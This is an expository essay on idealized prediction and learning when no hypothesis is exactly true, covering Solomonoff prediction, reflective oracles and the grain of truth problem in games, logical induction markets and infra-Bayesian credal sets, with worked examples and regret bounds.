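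−½·log₂(2/3) − ½·log₂(1/3) ≈ 1.085 bits,

compared with 1 bit for the fair-coin law. More data doesn't help. With probability 1, the random walk returns to zero infinitely often, so the predictor keeps switching from near certainty in one false hypothesis to near certainty in the other. It would have done better to learn nothing, since its initial equal weights give heads a probability of exactly 1/2.

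The regret guarantee still holds, because the predictor's total loss is at most one bit more than that of the better hypothesis. But the guarantee is of little use when both hypotheses are bad. Demski and Garrabrant point out that without realizability, a predictor can oscillate endlessly, give miscalibrated probabilities, and make bad estimates of averages, hidden variables and causes. The coin example shows oscillation, miscalibration and bad estimates of averages. When the predictor gives heads a probability of 2/3, heads comes up only half the time.

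M avoids this problem because its mixture includes the fair coin, which limits its total loss over n flips to n bits plus a constant. M therefore cannot lose 1.085 bits per flip indefinitely, even in a world whose law is missing from the mixture. It also handles a single coin whose bias is uncomputable.

M predicts much worse than the true law when every computable predictor does. This happens with the earlier series of coins, whose biases depend on the digits of Ω. Each of those coins also has a bias of 1/3 or 2/3, but M in effect treats them all as fair. Its predictions there are uninformative, whereas those of the two-hypothesis predictor are confident and wrong. A practical predictor with a limited hypothesis class can fail in either way.

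Even M's guarantee covers only predictions. Demski and Garrabrant knew of no optimality result for AIXI's actions that didn't assume realizability. Realizability isn't sufficient for good behavior either. Leike's *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) shows that an unlucky choice of prior can make AIXI behave very badly in computable environments.

### What statisticians know about wrong models

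Statisticians call a model misspecified if none of its hypotheses is true. Bayesian inference may not then settle on the hypothesis closest to the truth, meaning the one with the lowest expected log loss, though many have assumed that it does. In the coin example, the two hypotheses are equally close, so there is no single closest one to settle on. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014) reports that inference can fail to settle on the closest hypothesis even when one is clearly closest.

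In their simplest experiment, a fair coin determines how each data point arises. On heads, x is a random number between −1 and 1, and y is random noise around zero. On tails, both x and y are exactly zero. The model contains curves of varying complexity, but wrongly assumes that the noise is equally strong everywhere. The best hypothesis is the flat line y = 0, and the points at the origin lie exactly on it. Yet as the data grew, Bayesian inference gave most of its weight to more and more complex curves, whose predictions of y had large squared errors. Without the points at the origin, Bayesian inference worked well.

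Bayesian inference did badly on squared error because of how it achieved a low log loss. No single hypothesis in the model can be confident at zero and uncertain elsewhere, as the data require, but a mixture of many curves that agree at zero and disagree elsewhere can. The mixture therefore had a lower log loss than the best hypothesis. Grünwald and van Ommen conclude that standard Bayesian inference is fine for anyone who cares only about log loss. Log loss is also the score for which M's regret guarantee holds in every world.

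They propose slowing learning by raising each hypothesis's likelihood, the probability it gives the data, to a power η called the learning rate. A rate of 1 gives ordinary Bayesian inference, and a rate of 0 leaves the weights unchanged. In the two-hypothesis example, η = 0.01 would keep the log odds at about one bit after 10,000 flips, and the expected excess loss on the next flip would fall from 0.085 to about 0.009 bits. The best rate depends on the unknown true distribution, so their method, SafeBayes, estimates it from the data. In one experiment with polynomials, the estimate was about 0.4. They caution that more study is needed to learn whether such failures occur in real data.

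### The grain of truth problem

When predictors observe each other, realizability can be contradictory as well as doubtful. In the game of matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) suppose in *Reflective Oracles* that both players are deterministic programs that know each other's code. If both could predict correctly, both would always win, which is impossible. If each tries to predict by running the other's code, neither finishes. Giving both players a halting oracle doesn't help, because the oracle only answers questions about programs that don't use one.

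Game theory avoids the contradiction with a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player could do better by changing only their own. At the equilibrium of matching pennies, each player chooses heads or tails with equal probability. But the concept doesn't explain how players who start out ignorant of each other would reach an equilibrium.

In 1993 the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that Bayesian players of an infinitely repeated game eventually play approximately a Nash equilibrium, provided that each gives positive prior probability to the strategies the others use. They called this condition a grain of truth. It is realizability applied to games. The condition is hard to meet because the other players are Bayesians too, so the class of strategies must contain the best responses of players who are uncertain which strategies in the class they face.

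*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) illustrates the difficulty with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. One class of strategies consists of those that cooperate until some fixed round, or until the opponent defects, and then defect forever. A Bayesian who considers only these strategies will end up playing one of them, so the class contains a grain of truth. Adding "tit for tat", which copies the opponent's last move, destroys this property because the best response may then lie outside the class. Players who use M have the same problem, since M considers only computable opponents and is not computable itself.

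### An oracle that can answer questions about its own users

Fallenstein and colleagues solved the problem of mutual prediction with a reflective oracle. A query consists of a program T, an input x and a fraction p, and asks:

*Is the probability that T outputs 1 on input x greater than p?*

T may toss coins and query the same oracle. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is greater than p and no if it is less. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

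This freedom removes the contradiction. Consider a program that queries the oracle about whether the program's own probability of outputting 1 is greater than 1/2, then outputs 1 if the answer is no and 0 if it is yes. (A standard technique lets programs refer to their own code.) If the oracle always answered yes, the program would never output 1, so the answer would be wrong. If it always answered no, the program would always output 1, so that answer would also be wrong. If the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, where random answers are allowed. Deutsch's condition gives the same solution for a bit that flips itself in a time loop.

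The oracle must also handle programs that may never output anything. If T outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5 and otherwise runs forever, the oracle can assign the missing 0.2 to either output or divide it between them. Every program then defines a proper probability distribution, so semimeasures are not needed. A program can find any of these probabilities by binary search, as an experimenter with a halting device could.

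Leike and colleagues proved that a Bayesian mixture of all these laws is itself one of them. The new predictor therefore belongs to its own hypothesis class, and so do programs designed to defeat it. Suppose an opponent asks the oracle whether the mixture gives the next bit a probability above 1/2 of being 1, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. The opponent's law is in the class, so the convergence guarantee applies and the total squared error is finite with probability 1. Whenever the mixture's probability differs from 1/2, the opponent's output is certain and the mixture's error is greater than 1/2, so this can happen only finitely often. After the last such time, the mixture's probability is exactly 1/2 and the oracle's answers are random.

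### Why the oracle is limit-computable

The first proof that reflective oracles exist gave no way to find one. Leike and colleagues then described an algorithm whose guesses converge to one:

1. List all queries. At stage k, choose a probability of answering yes for each of the first k, in multiples of 2^−k and close to the choices at the previous stage.
2. Run the programs in those queries for k steps each, using the chosen answers, and check whether their outputs already contradict any of the choices.
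3. If they do, try other choices. If all the choices at this stage fail, go back and revise an earlier stage.

A reflective oracle exists, and its rounded answers pass every check, so the search can always continue. Each stage has finitely many options, so the search revisits it only finitely many times. The guesses for every query therefore converge, which makes the resulting oracle limit-computable.

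Such an oracle cannot decide the halting problem. If it could, a program could use it to calculate the oracle's answer about that program, and then deterministically do the opposite. The oracle couldn't avoid this contradiction by randomizing, because it may randomize only when the probability in question is exactly p. When p is 1/2, a program that always gives the same output never meets that condition.

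With this choice of oracle, the new class contains all the computable measures and some uncomputable ones, but every measure in it is limit-computable. The mixture is therefore limit-computable, like M's predictions and unlike those of M^H. This doesn't contradict Hutter's proof that no limit-computable measure dominates all the others, because the class omits some limit-computable measures.

Some reflective oracles are stronger. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues point out in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) that any probability law is computable with some reflective oracle. The oracle's unconstrained answers about programs that never halt can encode arbitrary information, including whether given programs halt.

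### Players who learn about each other

Wyeth and colleagues, who include two of the three people who wrote the 2016 paper, write that it did not fully state or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem. They provide a solution and extend reflective oracles from bits to any finite set of symbols. In a known, computable, infinitely repeated game, Bayesian players who share a reflective oracle eventually play an approximate Nash equilibrium.

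Wyeth and colleagues also explain why earlier impossibility theorems don't apply. The economists Dean Foster and Peyton Young had shown that if you add small random amounts to the payoffs in a game like matching pennies, two actions almost never have exactly equal value. Rational players then have no reason to randomize, and they fail to learn to predict each other. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their class is countable and excludes arbitrary real-valued changes to the payoffs, and that the oracle's free choices can make two actions exactly equal in value. This answers the theorem, but the solution depends heavily on exact ties.

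If the players don't know the game, even a grain of truth may not be enough for them to play well. Leike and colleagues describe two players of matching pennies who each believe that leaving a certain routine would probably mean zero reward forever. One repeats heads, heads, tails, while the other always plays heads and wins only a third of the time. The second player could win two thirds of the time by switching to tails, but never tries it because of this belief.

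Thompson sampling solves this problem by forcing exploration. The player picks an environment at random according to the probability it currently assigns to each, acts for a while as if that environment were the real one, and then picks again. In any computable game where all players do this, the probability that each player's strategy is nearly a best response tends to 1.

The weakest assumption is that everyone uses the same oracle. Fallenstein and colleagues showed that for every Nash equilibrium of a simple game, some reflective oracle leads the players to it. If two drivers must choose the same side of the road, one oracle makes both choose left and another makes both choose right. Sharing an oracle therefore settles in advance a choice the players would otherwise have to coordinate. Wyeth and colleagues find the assumption hard to justify for people in general, though they speculate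 that it might suit people who share a culture.

A reflective oracle is more natural when a single agent predicts itself. Self-AIXI, which Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023, predicts its future actions from its past behaviour instead of planning them all, and picks the current action that looks best given those predictions. Wyeth and colleagues use a reflective oracle to construct such an agent whose own strategy belongs to the class it considers. They say the argument that Self-AIXI comes to act as well as AIXI still has gaps.

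### Agents that include themselves in their hypotheses

In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) remove the division between agent and environment from the hypotheses. Each hypothesis is a whole universe, which determines both what the agent observes and what it does. The agent therefore learns about itself the same way it learns about everything else. The paper uses reflective oracles to construct agents of this kind that consider every computable universe and still have a grain of truth about one another.

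In this framework, an agent's own actions are evidence about other agents. Specifying a universe's two agents takes about 2,000 bits if they have unrelated 1,000-bit programs, but little more than 1,000 if they are copies, so a prior that favours short programs strongly favours universes with similar agents. An agent that plays the prisoner's dilemma against its copy will expect the copy to make the same choice, and will cooperate. This is evidential decision theory, which recommends the action that would be the best evidence of a good outcome. Causal decision theory recommends defecting, because one player's choice does not cause the other's.

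Reflective oracles let a predictor include itself in its model without contradiction, but they don't make the model fit inside a small predictor. Demski and Garrabrant object that agents with these oracles still need unlimited processing power, and so know every consequence of their beliefs. The 1,000-cell predictor could store the correct program for its automaton and still be unable to predict what the program will do next. Logical induction addresses this kind of uncertainty, while infra-Bayesianism allows hypotheses that describe only part of the world.

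## Logical induction

When a predictor knows its world's program but not what the program will do next, it is uncertain about a mathematical fact. Ordinary probability theory does not allow this kind of uncertainty. If A logically implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. In classical logic every statement implies every mathematical truth, so if the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, the predictor must be as confident of that as it is that 1 + 1 = 2.

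*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a computable way to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. A predictor meets the paper's standard if no quickly computable betting strategy could win unlimited money from it. This standard doesn't assume realizability.

### A market in mathematical statements

Each day, the predictor publishes a price for every sentence of a formal language. A share in the sentence φ is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing otherwise, so its price on day n, written Pₙ(φ), serves as a probability. Meanwhile, a theorem prover adds to a list of proven sentences. For example, the list on day n could contain every sentence that has a proof of at most n characters in Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for whole numbers.

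A trader is a program that each day produces a rule for how many shares of each sentence to buy or sell, given the prices so far. It must be efficiently computable, meaning that the time it takes to produce the rule for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. The rule must also be continuous, so that a very small change in a price changes the number of shares traded only slightly.

Many shares will go unsettled for a long time, so the definition values a trader's holdings in every "plausible world". This is any assignment of truth values that respects "and", "or" and "not" and agrees with the theorems proven so far. A trader exploits the market if its net worth, across all days and plausible worlds, never falls below some fixed level but has no upper limit. A market is a logical inductor if it meets the logical induction criterion:

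*No efficiently computable trader exploits the market.*

If "1 + 1 = 2" cost 50 cents forever, a trader could buy one share a day. Its possible losses would stop growing once the proof appeared, and it would then gain 50 cents a day. A trader can also profit from sentences that are never proved or disproved. Suppose PA proves "φ or ψ" but neither φ nor ψ. Ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents cost $5. Once the theorem prover lists "φ or ψ", the shares together are worth at least $10 in every plausible world.

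The logical induction criterion weakens the classical requirement that rational probabilities never let a bookmaker guarantee a profit. No one with limited time for mathematics could meet it, because a bookmaker who knows one more theorem can always find a winning bet.

Each law in M's mixture must assign a probability to every observation, but a trader can bet on one pattern and ignore everything else. Suppose there is an endless series of groups of seven sentences. Exactly three sentences in each group are true, but nobody can quickly tell which. The seven prices will eventually add up to about $3, because otherwise a trader could profit by buying or selling all seven. The market can therefore learn a partial regularity without a complete law for the sentences.

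### How the algorithm sets prices

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable logical inductor exists for every computable theorem prover. Their algorithm does the following each day:

1. List the traders. The algorithm goes through all pairs of a program and a polynomial, and runs each program for at most the number of steps that the polynomial allows. A program that produces no valid rule in time makes no trade that day. The list therefore includes every efficiently computable trader, and nobody has to solve the halting problem to compile it. On day n only the first n traders take part.
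2. Cap their budgets. For each trader k and each budget of b dollars, the algorithm makes a copy of the trader and scales down its orders so that it can't lose more than b dollars in any plausible world.
3. Combine the copies into one large trader, giving each the weight 2^−(k+b). The most that all the copies together can lose is $2.
4. Find prices at which the large trader gains almost nothing.

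The last step uses a fixed-point argument. Take any set of prices, and adjust each one by the large trader's order at those prices:

new price = old price + number of shares bought,

where sales count as negative purchases, and any result below 0 or above 1 moves to the nearest limit. This adjustment is continuous, so by a theorem of the mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer, some set of prices stays the same under it. At those prices the large trader buys a share only if it costs $1 and sells one only if it costs nothing, so it can't profit whatever the truth turns out to be. A computer can search for fractions close enough to these prices that the gain on day n is at most 2^−n dollars. Over all days, the large trader then gains at most $1.

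If some trader could exploit the market without ever losing as much as b dollars, its copy with a budget of b dollars would make the same trades. The large trader would receive a fixed share of that copy's unlimited winnings and lose at most $2 in total on the other copies, so it would exploit the market too. Since the large trader can't exploit the market, no trader on the list can.

The argument would fail if traders could respond discontinuously to prices. Consider a sentence that is true exactly when its own price today is below 50 cents, and a trader that buys it below 50 cents and sells it otherwise. This trader buys or sells at every price. A trader that moves continuously from buying to selling must do neither at some price in between. Meulemans and colleagues also use a fixed-point argument to show that their self-predicting agents exist, but unlike a logical inductor, those agents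 need an oracle.

### A distant digit of π

Let the nth sentence say that the digit of π at position A(n, n) is a 7, where A is the fast-growing Ackermann function. A(3, 3) is 61, but A(4, 4) is roughly a tower of exponents made of seven 2s. The sentences are easy to write down, but calculating the digits soon takes far too long.

Suppose that one in ten of these digits is a 7, but that the price of the nth sentence on day n keeps returning to 20 cents. A trader can sell a share at that price. It gains 20 cents if the digit is not a 7 and loses 80 cents if it is, for an average gain of

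0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 80 = 10 cents.

Until the theorem prover reaches the digit, the bet is lost in some plausible worlds, so the trader must limit its outstanding bets and wait. The wait is immensely long, but the criterion has no deadline. If the trader risks a small, fixed fraction of its money each time, it can't lose more than it started with, and its winnings have no limit. A buyer could do the same if the price kept returning to 5 cents. In a logical inductor, the price of the nth sentence on day n must therefore approach 10 cents. Much later, when the theorem prover settles the digit, the price moves to 0 or $1.

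The theorem assumes that the digits look random to traders, meaning that no quick rule, even one that uses the market's prices, can pick out sentences that are true at a rate other than one in ten. Nobody has proved this, or even that a tenth of all the digits of π are 7s. If such a rule did exist, traders would use it and the prices would reflect it.

A similar theorem covers statements that are always true. Suppose a slow program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input, but PA can't prove this in general. PA can still prove it for each particular input n, because the program's run on n can be written out as a proof. The price of "the output on input n is 0, 1 or 2" on day n then approaches $1 as n grows, even if the program needs vastly more than n days to finish.

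The criterion gives some protection against the poor calibration seen in the coin predictor with two false hypotheses. Take a quickly generated list of sentences that PA can settle, and suppose that infinitely many have a price near 80 cents on the day assigned to them. If the proportion of these that are true converges, it converges to a value near 80%. However, it may not converge. Garrabrant and colleagues describe sentences in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, where one distant digit of π decides whether a whole block is true or false. A price of 50 cents is right for each sentence, but by the end of a long block, nearly all the sentences so far may have turned out the same way. In such cases the theorem guarantees only that the average error comes arbitrarily close to zero infinitely often.

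### Sentences that no proof settles

The price of every sentence converges, even if the axioms neither prove nor refute the sentence. If a price kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could repeatedly buy low and sell high. The limiting prices, P∞, also obey the laws of probability.

Consistency in the limit is not hard to achieve on its own. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) extends the axioms of arithmetic to a complete, consistent set that an algorithm can identify in the limit, and gives every sentence in the set probability 1 and every other sentence probability 0. But this assigns certainty even to sentences that the axioms of arithmetic neither prove nor disprove.

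A logical inductor's limiting price for an undecidable sentence stays strictly between 0 and $1. If the price fell to 0, a trader starting with $1 could spend 50 cents on one share when the price was below 50 cents, 25 cents on another when it was below 25 cents, and so on, buying an unlimited number of shares. Some plausible worlds always make the sentence true, so the trader's net worth in those worlds would have no limit. The limiting price of an undecidable sentence φ is at least C·2^−K(φ) away from 0 and $1, for some positive constant C, so the guaranteed gap is larger for simpler sentences.

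For the material whose energy gap the axioms of set theory can't settle, a logical inductor based on those axioms will permanently give the existence of a gap a probability strictly between 0 and 1, provided the axioms are consistent. The inductor can still make definite forecasts for finite samples. If the machine encoded in the material never halts, then for any computable function f, the probability the inductor gives on day n to the machine halting within f(n) steps approaches zero as n grows.

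### Domination of M

To compare a logical inductor with M, add symbols b₁, b₂, … to the language, where bₖ means that the kth observation is 1 and the axioms say nothing about these symbols. For a string x, let P∞(x) be the limiting probability that the first observations are x. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that for some positive constant C and every string x,

P∞(x) > C·M(x).

The total log loss of P∞ therefore exceeds M's by at most a constant on every sequence, so P∞ has the same regret and convergence guarantees as M, apart from the size of the constants.

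M does not dominate P∞. Let the kth observation be the truth value of the kth sentence of arithmetic, and consider the set of streams that describe a complete, consistent extension of PA. By another theorem, if an algorithm can generate a list of sentences consistent with the axioms, then P∞ gives a positive probability to all of them being true together. P∞ therefore gives this set of streams a positive probability.

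M gives the same set probability zero. Otherwise, a machine fed with coin flips would print such a stream with positive probability, and fixing a suitable initial sequence of flips would raise this probability above 90%. An algorithm could then take any program and calculate how often the machine's stream marks the statement "this program outputs 1" as true and how often it marks it as false, stopping as soon as either answer reached 40%. If the program outputs 1, PA proves it, so fewer than 10% of the streams mark the statement as false and the algorithm stops at "true". If the program outputs 0, the algorithm stops at "false". It would therefore separate every program that outputs 1 from every program that outputs 0, which no algorithm can do, as in the example of the differential equation with no computable solution.

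The theorem about lists of sentences also applies to Dai's black box. The sentences "The box's kth answer is yes if and only if program k halts", one for each k, form a consistent list, so P∞ gives a positive probability to the box always being right. M's class contains no law under which the box is always right. If the box is right whenever people can check it, the hypothesis that it is always right becomes more probable under P∞ relative to the hypothesis that its answers are random.

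But the axioms of PA don't fully determine what "halts" means. PA has unintended interpretations that contain infinitely large "numbers", and in some of these a program that actually runs forever halts after an infinitely large number of steps. The inductor can't rule these interpretations out, so its confidence in the box is not exactly confidence that the box is right about which programs actually halt.

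P∞ is not a universal predictor for uncomputable worlds either. It is limit-computable, so by the diagonal argument it fails on some limit-computable sequence. The domination theorem also guarantees no better performance than M's on the digits of Ω, and PA can determine only finitely many of those digits.

### Daily prices and real observations

Calculating P∞ exactly would take infinitely many days, so the algorithm never outputs it. The domination theorem therefore compares two idealized predictors that nobody can run. The daily prices are computable, but they can do much worse than M.

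Let χₙ be a sentence that says its own price on day n is below 50 cents. As n grows, the price of χₙ on day n approaches 50 cents, and traders can't efficiently tell which side of 50 cents it will be on. The daily forecasts therefore lose about one bit per sentence forever on a computable sequence, as in Putnam's construction, while M's total loss stays bounded.

A slow trader could find out whether χₙ is true by running the market algorithm up to day n. It would buy χₙ when the price was below 50 cents and sell it otherwise, gaining at least 50 cents each time. So no computable market can withstand every computable trader, and the traders' speed must be limited in some way.

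Observations can enter the market in two ways. The theorem prover can list them as if they were theorems, but then the whole list, including the observations, must be computable. Alternatively, the prices can be conditioned on them, using Pₙ(φ | ψ₁ and … and ψₙ), where ψ₁, ψ₂, … describe the observations. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the conditioned market is again a logical inductor if an efficient program can generate the whole sequence of descriptions. A record of quantum coin flips almost certainly meets neither condition. Garrabrant and colleagues mention that one could add a random bit to the market each day, but leave this outside the scope of their paper.

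Part of the proof seems to hold even in an uncomputable world. On day n the algorithm needs only a finite list of sentences, which can come from any source, and the fixed-point prices limit the large trader's gain in every world. So efficient traders should still be unable to exploit a market that received uncomputable observations.

It is less clear what this would imply about the quality of its forecasts. Many of the results about good forecasts rely on a trader that can compute when a bet has been settled, for example by running the theorem prover. The trader can't do this if the settlement depends on observations that no program can reproduce. The domination theorem covers uncomputable streams, but only for a predictor that can compute forever before each forecast.

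### Speed, generality and action

A logical inductor offers no useful guarantee about how soon its prices become good. If a computable function gave a day by which the price of any theorem would be within any given distance of $1, a program could decide whether any sentence was a theorem. It would search for a proof and, at the same time, for a day on which the price was lower than the function allowed. One of the searches would always succeed, but no program can decide which sentences are theorems of a theory as strong as PA. The criterion also ignores any finite number of days, so the market would still be a logical inductor if someone set every price to 0 on day 23. By contrast, M's bound on squared error is a definite number once the length of the true law's program is known.

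The algorithm is also extremely slow. To check a set of prices, it considers every combination of truth values for the sentences being traded, or about 10^90 combinations for 300 sentences. Garrabrant and colleagues call it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical" and defend it as an account of good reasoning rather than as a tool. As such an account, it has an advantage over M because a computer could run it in principle.

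The class of traders can also be changed. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account of the theory, notes that polynomial time is not crucial to the definition. Allowing only faster traders would make the market quicker to run, but the market would learn fewer patterns.

A logical inductor also doesn't always become certain in the limit of a general law, "for every x, …", even if it confirms every instance, because of the same unintended interpretations of arithmetic. One might want a reasoner that always does, but no method that an algorithm can approximate has this property while also being consistent in the limit.

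The theory also does not cover how to act. A logical inductor has no way to choose which questions to use its computing time on, whereas a person making a decision can concentrate on the few calculations that matter for it.

Later researchers have looked for other ways to estimate unproven quantities. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) contrasts logical induction, which gives more weight to algorithms that have predicted well, with estimates based on informal arguments about the quantity itself. Such an estimate might treat two expressions as independent until someone gives an argument that they are related. This approach could help with a single question that has no track record, but researchers are still developing its basic principles. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, continues to present logical induction as one way to assign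 probabilities to unproven statements.

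## Infra-Bayesian prediction with sets of probability distributions

Every law in M's mixture has to give a probability to every observation, even when the world is only partly lawful. In 2020, Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel proposed infra-Bayesianism in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* as a solution to failures of realizability. In this theory, a hypothesis can describe one part of the world and leave the rest open, as "every other bit is a 0" does. They aimed to get good behaviour by assuming only that the environment has some easily computed properties, not that the whole environment is easy to compute.

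### Sets of probability laws

In the simplest version, a hypothesis is a credal set, which is a set of probability laws that is closed and convex. Convex means that it contains every weighted average of its members, and closed means that it contains their limits. The agent values an action a by its worst-case expected payoff over the credal set C,

value(a) = the minimum, over all μ in C, of the expected payoff of a under μ,

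and chooses the action with the highest value. Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, explains that requiring C to be closed and convex costs nothing, because adding averages and limits to a set never changes the minimum.

Kosoy motivates the rule with the Ellsberg paradox. One urn contains 50 red and 50 black balls, and another contains 100 balls in unknown proportions. For either urn, people usually value a $100 bet on red as highly as one on black, but they value both bets less for the second urn. No single probability of red explains this, because the values of the two bets on an urn would have to add up to $100, making equally valued bets worth $50 each for either urn. A credal set can explain it. If the chance of red in the second urn could be anything from 40% to 60%, each bet on that urn is worth $40 under the rule, while each bet on the first is worth $50. Uncertainty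 to which the agent assigns no probabilities is called Knightian, after the economist Frank Knight.

### Betting on a half-lawful stream

Suppose every even-numbered bit of a stream is 0, and the odd-numbered bits follow no computable law. Before each bit, an agent can bet on 0, bet on 1 or abstain. It gains 1 for a correct bet, loses 1 for a wrong one, and gets 0 for abstaining.

Let C be the set of all laws under which the even-numbered bits are certain to be 0. The true law is uncomputable, but it belongs to C, and C has a one-line description. On an even-numbered bit, betting on 0 pays 1 under every law in C. If the agent bets on an odd-numbered bit, choosing 0 with probability q and 1 with probability r, its expected payoff is q − r if the bit is 0 and r − q if the bit is 1. The worst case is therefore −|q − r|, which is never above zero, while abstaining guarantees zero. The agent therefore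 bets only on the even-numbered bits and is certain to earn 1/2 per step on average, whatever determines the odd-numbered bits.

An agent that used M would bet on the bit to which M assigned the higher probability. This eventually works on the even-numbered bits, because the rescaled version of M learns any computable pattern that covers only some of the bits. *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, 2011) proves this by analyzing programs that reproduce the history so far and then break the pattern. An algorithm can detect the break and cut off the output there, so these programs can be treated like programs that print one finite string and stop. Along any infinite sequence, the share of M's total weight that comes from such programs approaches zero.

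Raw M's probability for a bit fixed by such a pattern can fail to approach 1, because M also assigns some probability to the stream ending, and on some streams this probability keeps returning to a substantial level. Lattimore and colleagues show this for repeated bits, and the same construction seems to work when the even-numbered bits are always 0. The failure is harmless for betting, because the raw probability of the correct bit stays above a fixed positive number while that of the wrong bit tends to zero. Bets based on either version of M are therefore eventually correct.

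M can do badly on the odd-numbered bits. The agent has a reason to abstain only when M gives 0 and 1 exactly equal probabilities, and an adversary could set each odd-numbered bit to whichever value M gives the lower probability. The agent would then lose 1 on every odd-numbered bit it bet on. If it never abstained, its average payoff would tend to 0 instead of 1/2.

Yet M's log loss on this stream is almost ideal, and its probabilities for the odd-numbered bits approach 1/2, as they do with Dai's adversary. An agent that bet only when M's probability exceeded 0.51 would lose only finitely many of these bets, so a small safety margin fixes M's problem here. M also has an advantage if the odd-numbered bits follow a rule. If they were the binary digits of π, an agent using M would eventually win every bet, while an agent whose only hypothesis was C would still earn 1/2 per step.

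### Value in the branches that did not happen

Updating a credal set is harder than updating a single probability distribution. If the agent simply conditions each distribution in the set on what it has seen, it may abandon a plan it had good reason to make.

Diffractor and Vanessa illustrate this with a fair coin. The agent sees the result, says "heads" or "tails", and receives a reward that depends on which of two environments it is in. In COPY, the reward is 1 if the agent names the side that came up and 0 otherwise. In REVERSE HEADS, the reward after heads is 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads", and the reward after tails is always 0.5. The agent has no probabilities for the two environments and must give a definite answer.

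Saying "tails" after tails helps in COPY and does no harm in REVERSE HEADS, so any good plan includes it. Since tails comes up half the time, this contributes 0.5 to the plan's expected reward in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. The answer after heads determines the rest:

| Answer after heads | Expected reward in COPY | Expected reward in REVERSE HEADS | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Heads" | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 | 0.25 + 0 = 0.25 | 0.25 |
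| "Tails" | 0.5 + 0 = 0.5 | 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75 | 0.5 |

The best plan is therefore to say "tails" after heads too. But once the coin lands heads, each answer earns 1 in one environment and 0 in the other. If the agent considers only what can still happen, both answers have a worst case of 0, and it no longer has a reason to follow its plan. To stay consistent, it has to remember that it could have counted on 0.5 from the tails branch in COPY but only 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS.

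Infra-Bayesianism stores this information by replacing each probability law with an affine measure, or a-measure. This is a pair (λμ, b), where μ is a probability law, λ is a weight and b is an offset. It gives a payoff f the value

λ·(expected value of f under μ) + b.

An inframeasure is a set of such pairs that meets some technical conditions. The value of f under an inframeasure is the lowest value that any of its pairs gives f. An inframeasure is an infradistribution if a constant payoff of 0 has value 0 and a constant payoff of 1 has value 1. A credal set is the case where every λ is 1 and every b is 0. Brittany Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, the introduction that Kosoy and Appel now recommend, uses only credal sets for simplicity.

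When the agent observes an event L, each pair changes as follows:

(λμ, b) → (λμ restricted to L, b + λ·(expected payoff under μ from outcomes outside L)).

The agent then rescales the whole set so that it is an infradistribution again. After heads, COPY has an offset of 0.5 and REVERSE HEADS an offset of 0.25, which restores the preference for "tails". If the set contains only one pair, the rule reduces to ordinary Bayesian updating.

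The new offset depends on the payoffs, so two agents with the same hypotheses and observations can end up with different infradistributions if their goals differ. This makes the theory a less natural account of pure prediction than M, whose probabilities don't depend on how they are used.

### Learning which partial hypotheses hold

An agent rarely knows in advance which partial hypothesis is true. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, study an agent that chooses an action in each of T rounds, sees an outcome and receives a reward between 0 and 1. Each hypothesis assigns every action a credal set of probability distributions over outcomes. A world is consistent with a hypothesis if, in every round, the true distribution lies in the set for the chosen action. This distribution may change from round to round, may depend on the agent's past behaviour and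 need not follow any computable rule.

They define the agent's regret against a hypothesis as

T × (the best worst-case reward per round under the hypothesis) − the agent's expected total reward,

in whichever consistent world makes this largest. Several hypotheses can be true at once, and an agent with low regret against all of them does about as well as the most favourable true one guarantees. In the betting game, "anything can happen" guarantees 0 per step, "the even-numbered bits are 0" guarantees 1/2, and "all bits are 0" guarantees 1. If all three are true, a successful learner's average payoff approaches 1.

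Their learning algorithm resembles the market of logical induction. Each hypothesis has a bettor, and the algorithm sets its forecasts so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens. If the forecasts kept straying from what a true hypothesis allows, its bettor would eventually own more than all the wealth, which is impossible. With N hypotheses, the total squared error over all rounds is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

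ln(2N/δ).

(The error in each round is the Hellinger distance between the forecast and the closest law that the true hypothesis allows. Hellinger distance is a standard measure of how different two laws are.) If the hypotheses are all those with 100-bit descriptions and δ is 1%, this is about 75, close to the 69 in M's guarantees for a 100-bit law.

A forecast can be compatible with a true hypothesis and still be too optimistic. For example, if a hypothesis guarantees an average reward of at least 0.7 and the true average is 0.8, a forecast of 0.9 never contradicts the hypothesis. The algorithm therefore includes a pessimistic bettor that profits whenever the forecasts overestimate the reward. This limits the total overestimate to a multiple of √T.

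Accurate forecasts are not enough for good decisions, because the agent may have to give up reward to find out which hypotheses are true. Appel and Kosoy define a coefficient that measures this trade-off and use it to characterize which classes of hypotheses are learnable, meaning that regret over T rounds grows no faster than T^p for some p below 1. For two important types of problem, regret grows roughly like √T, so average regret per round tends to zero.

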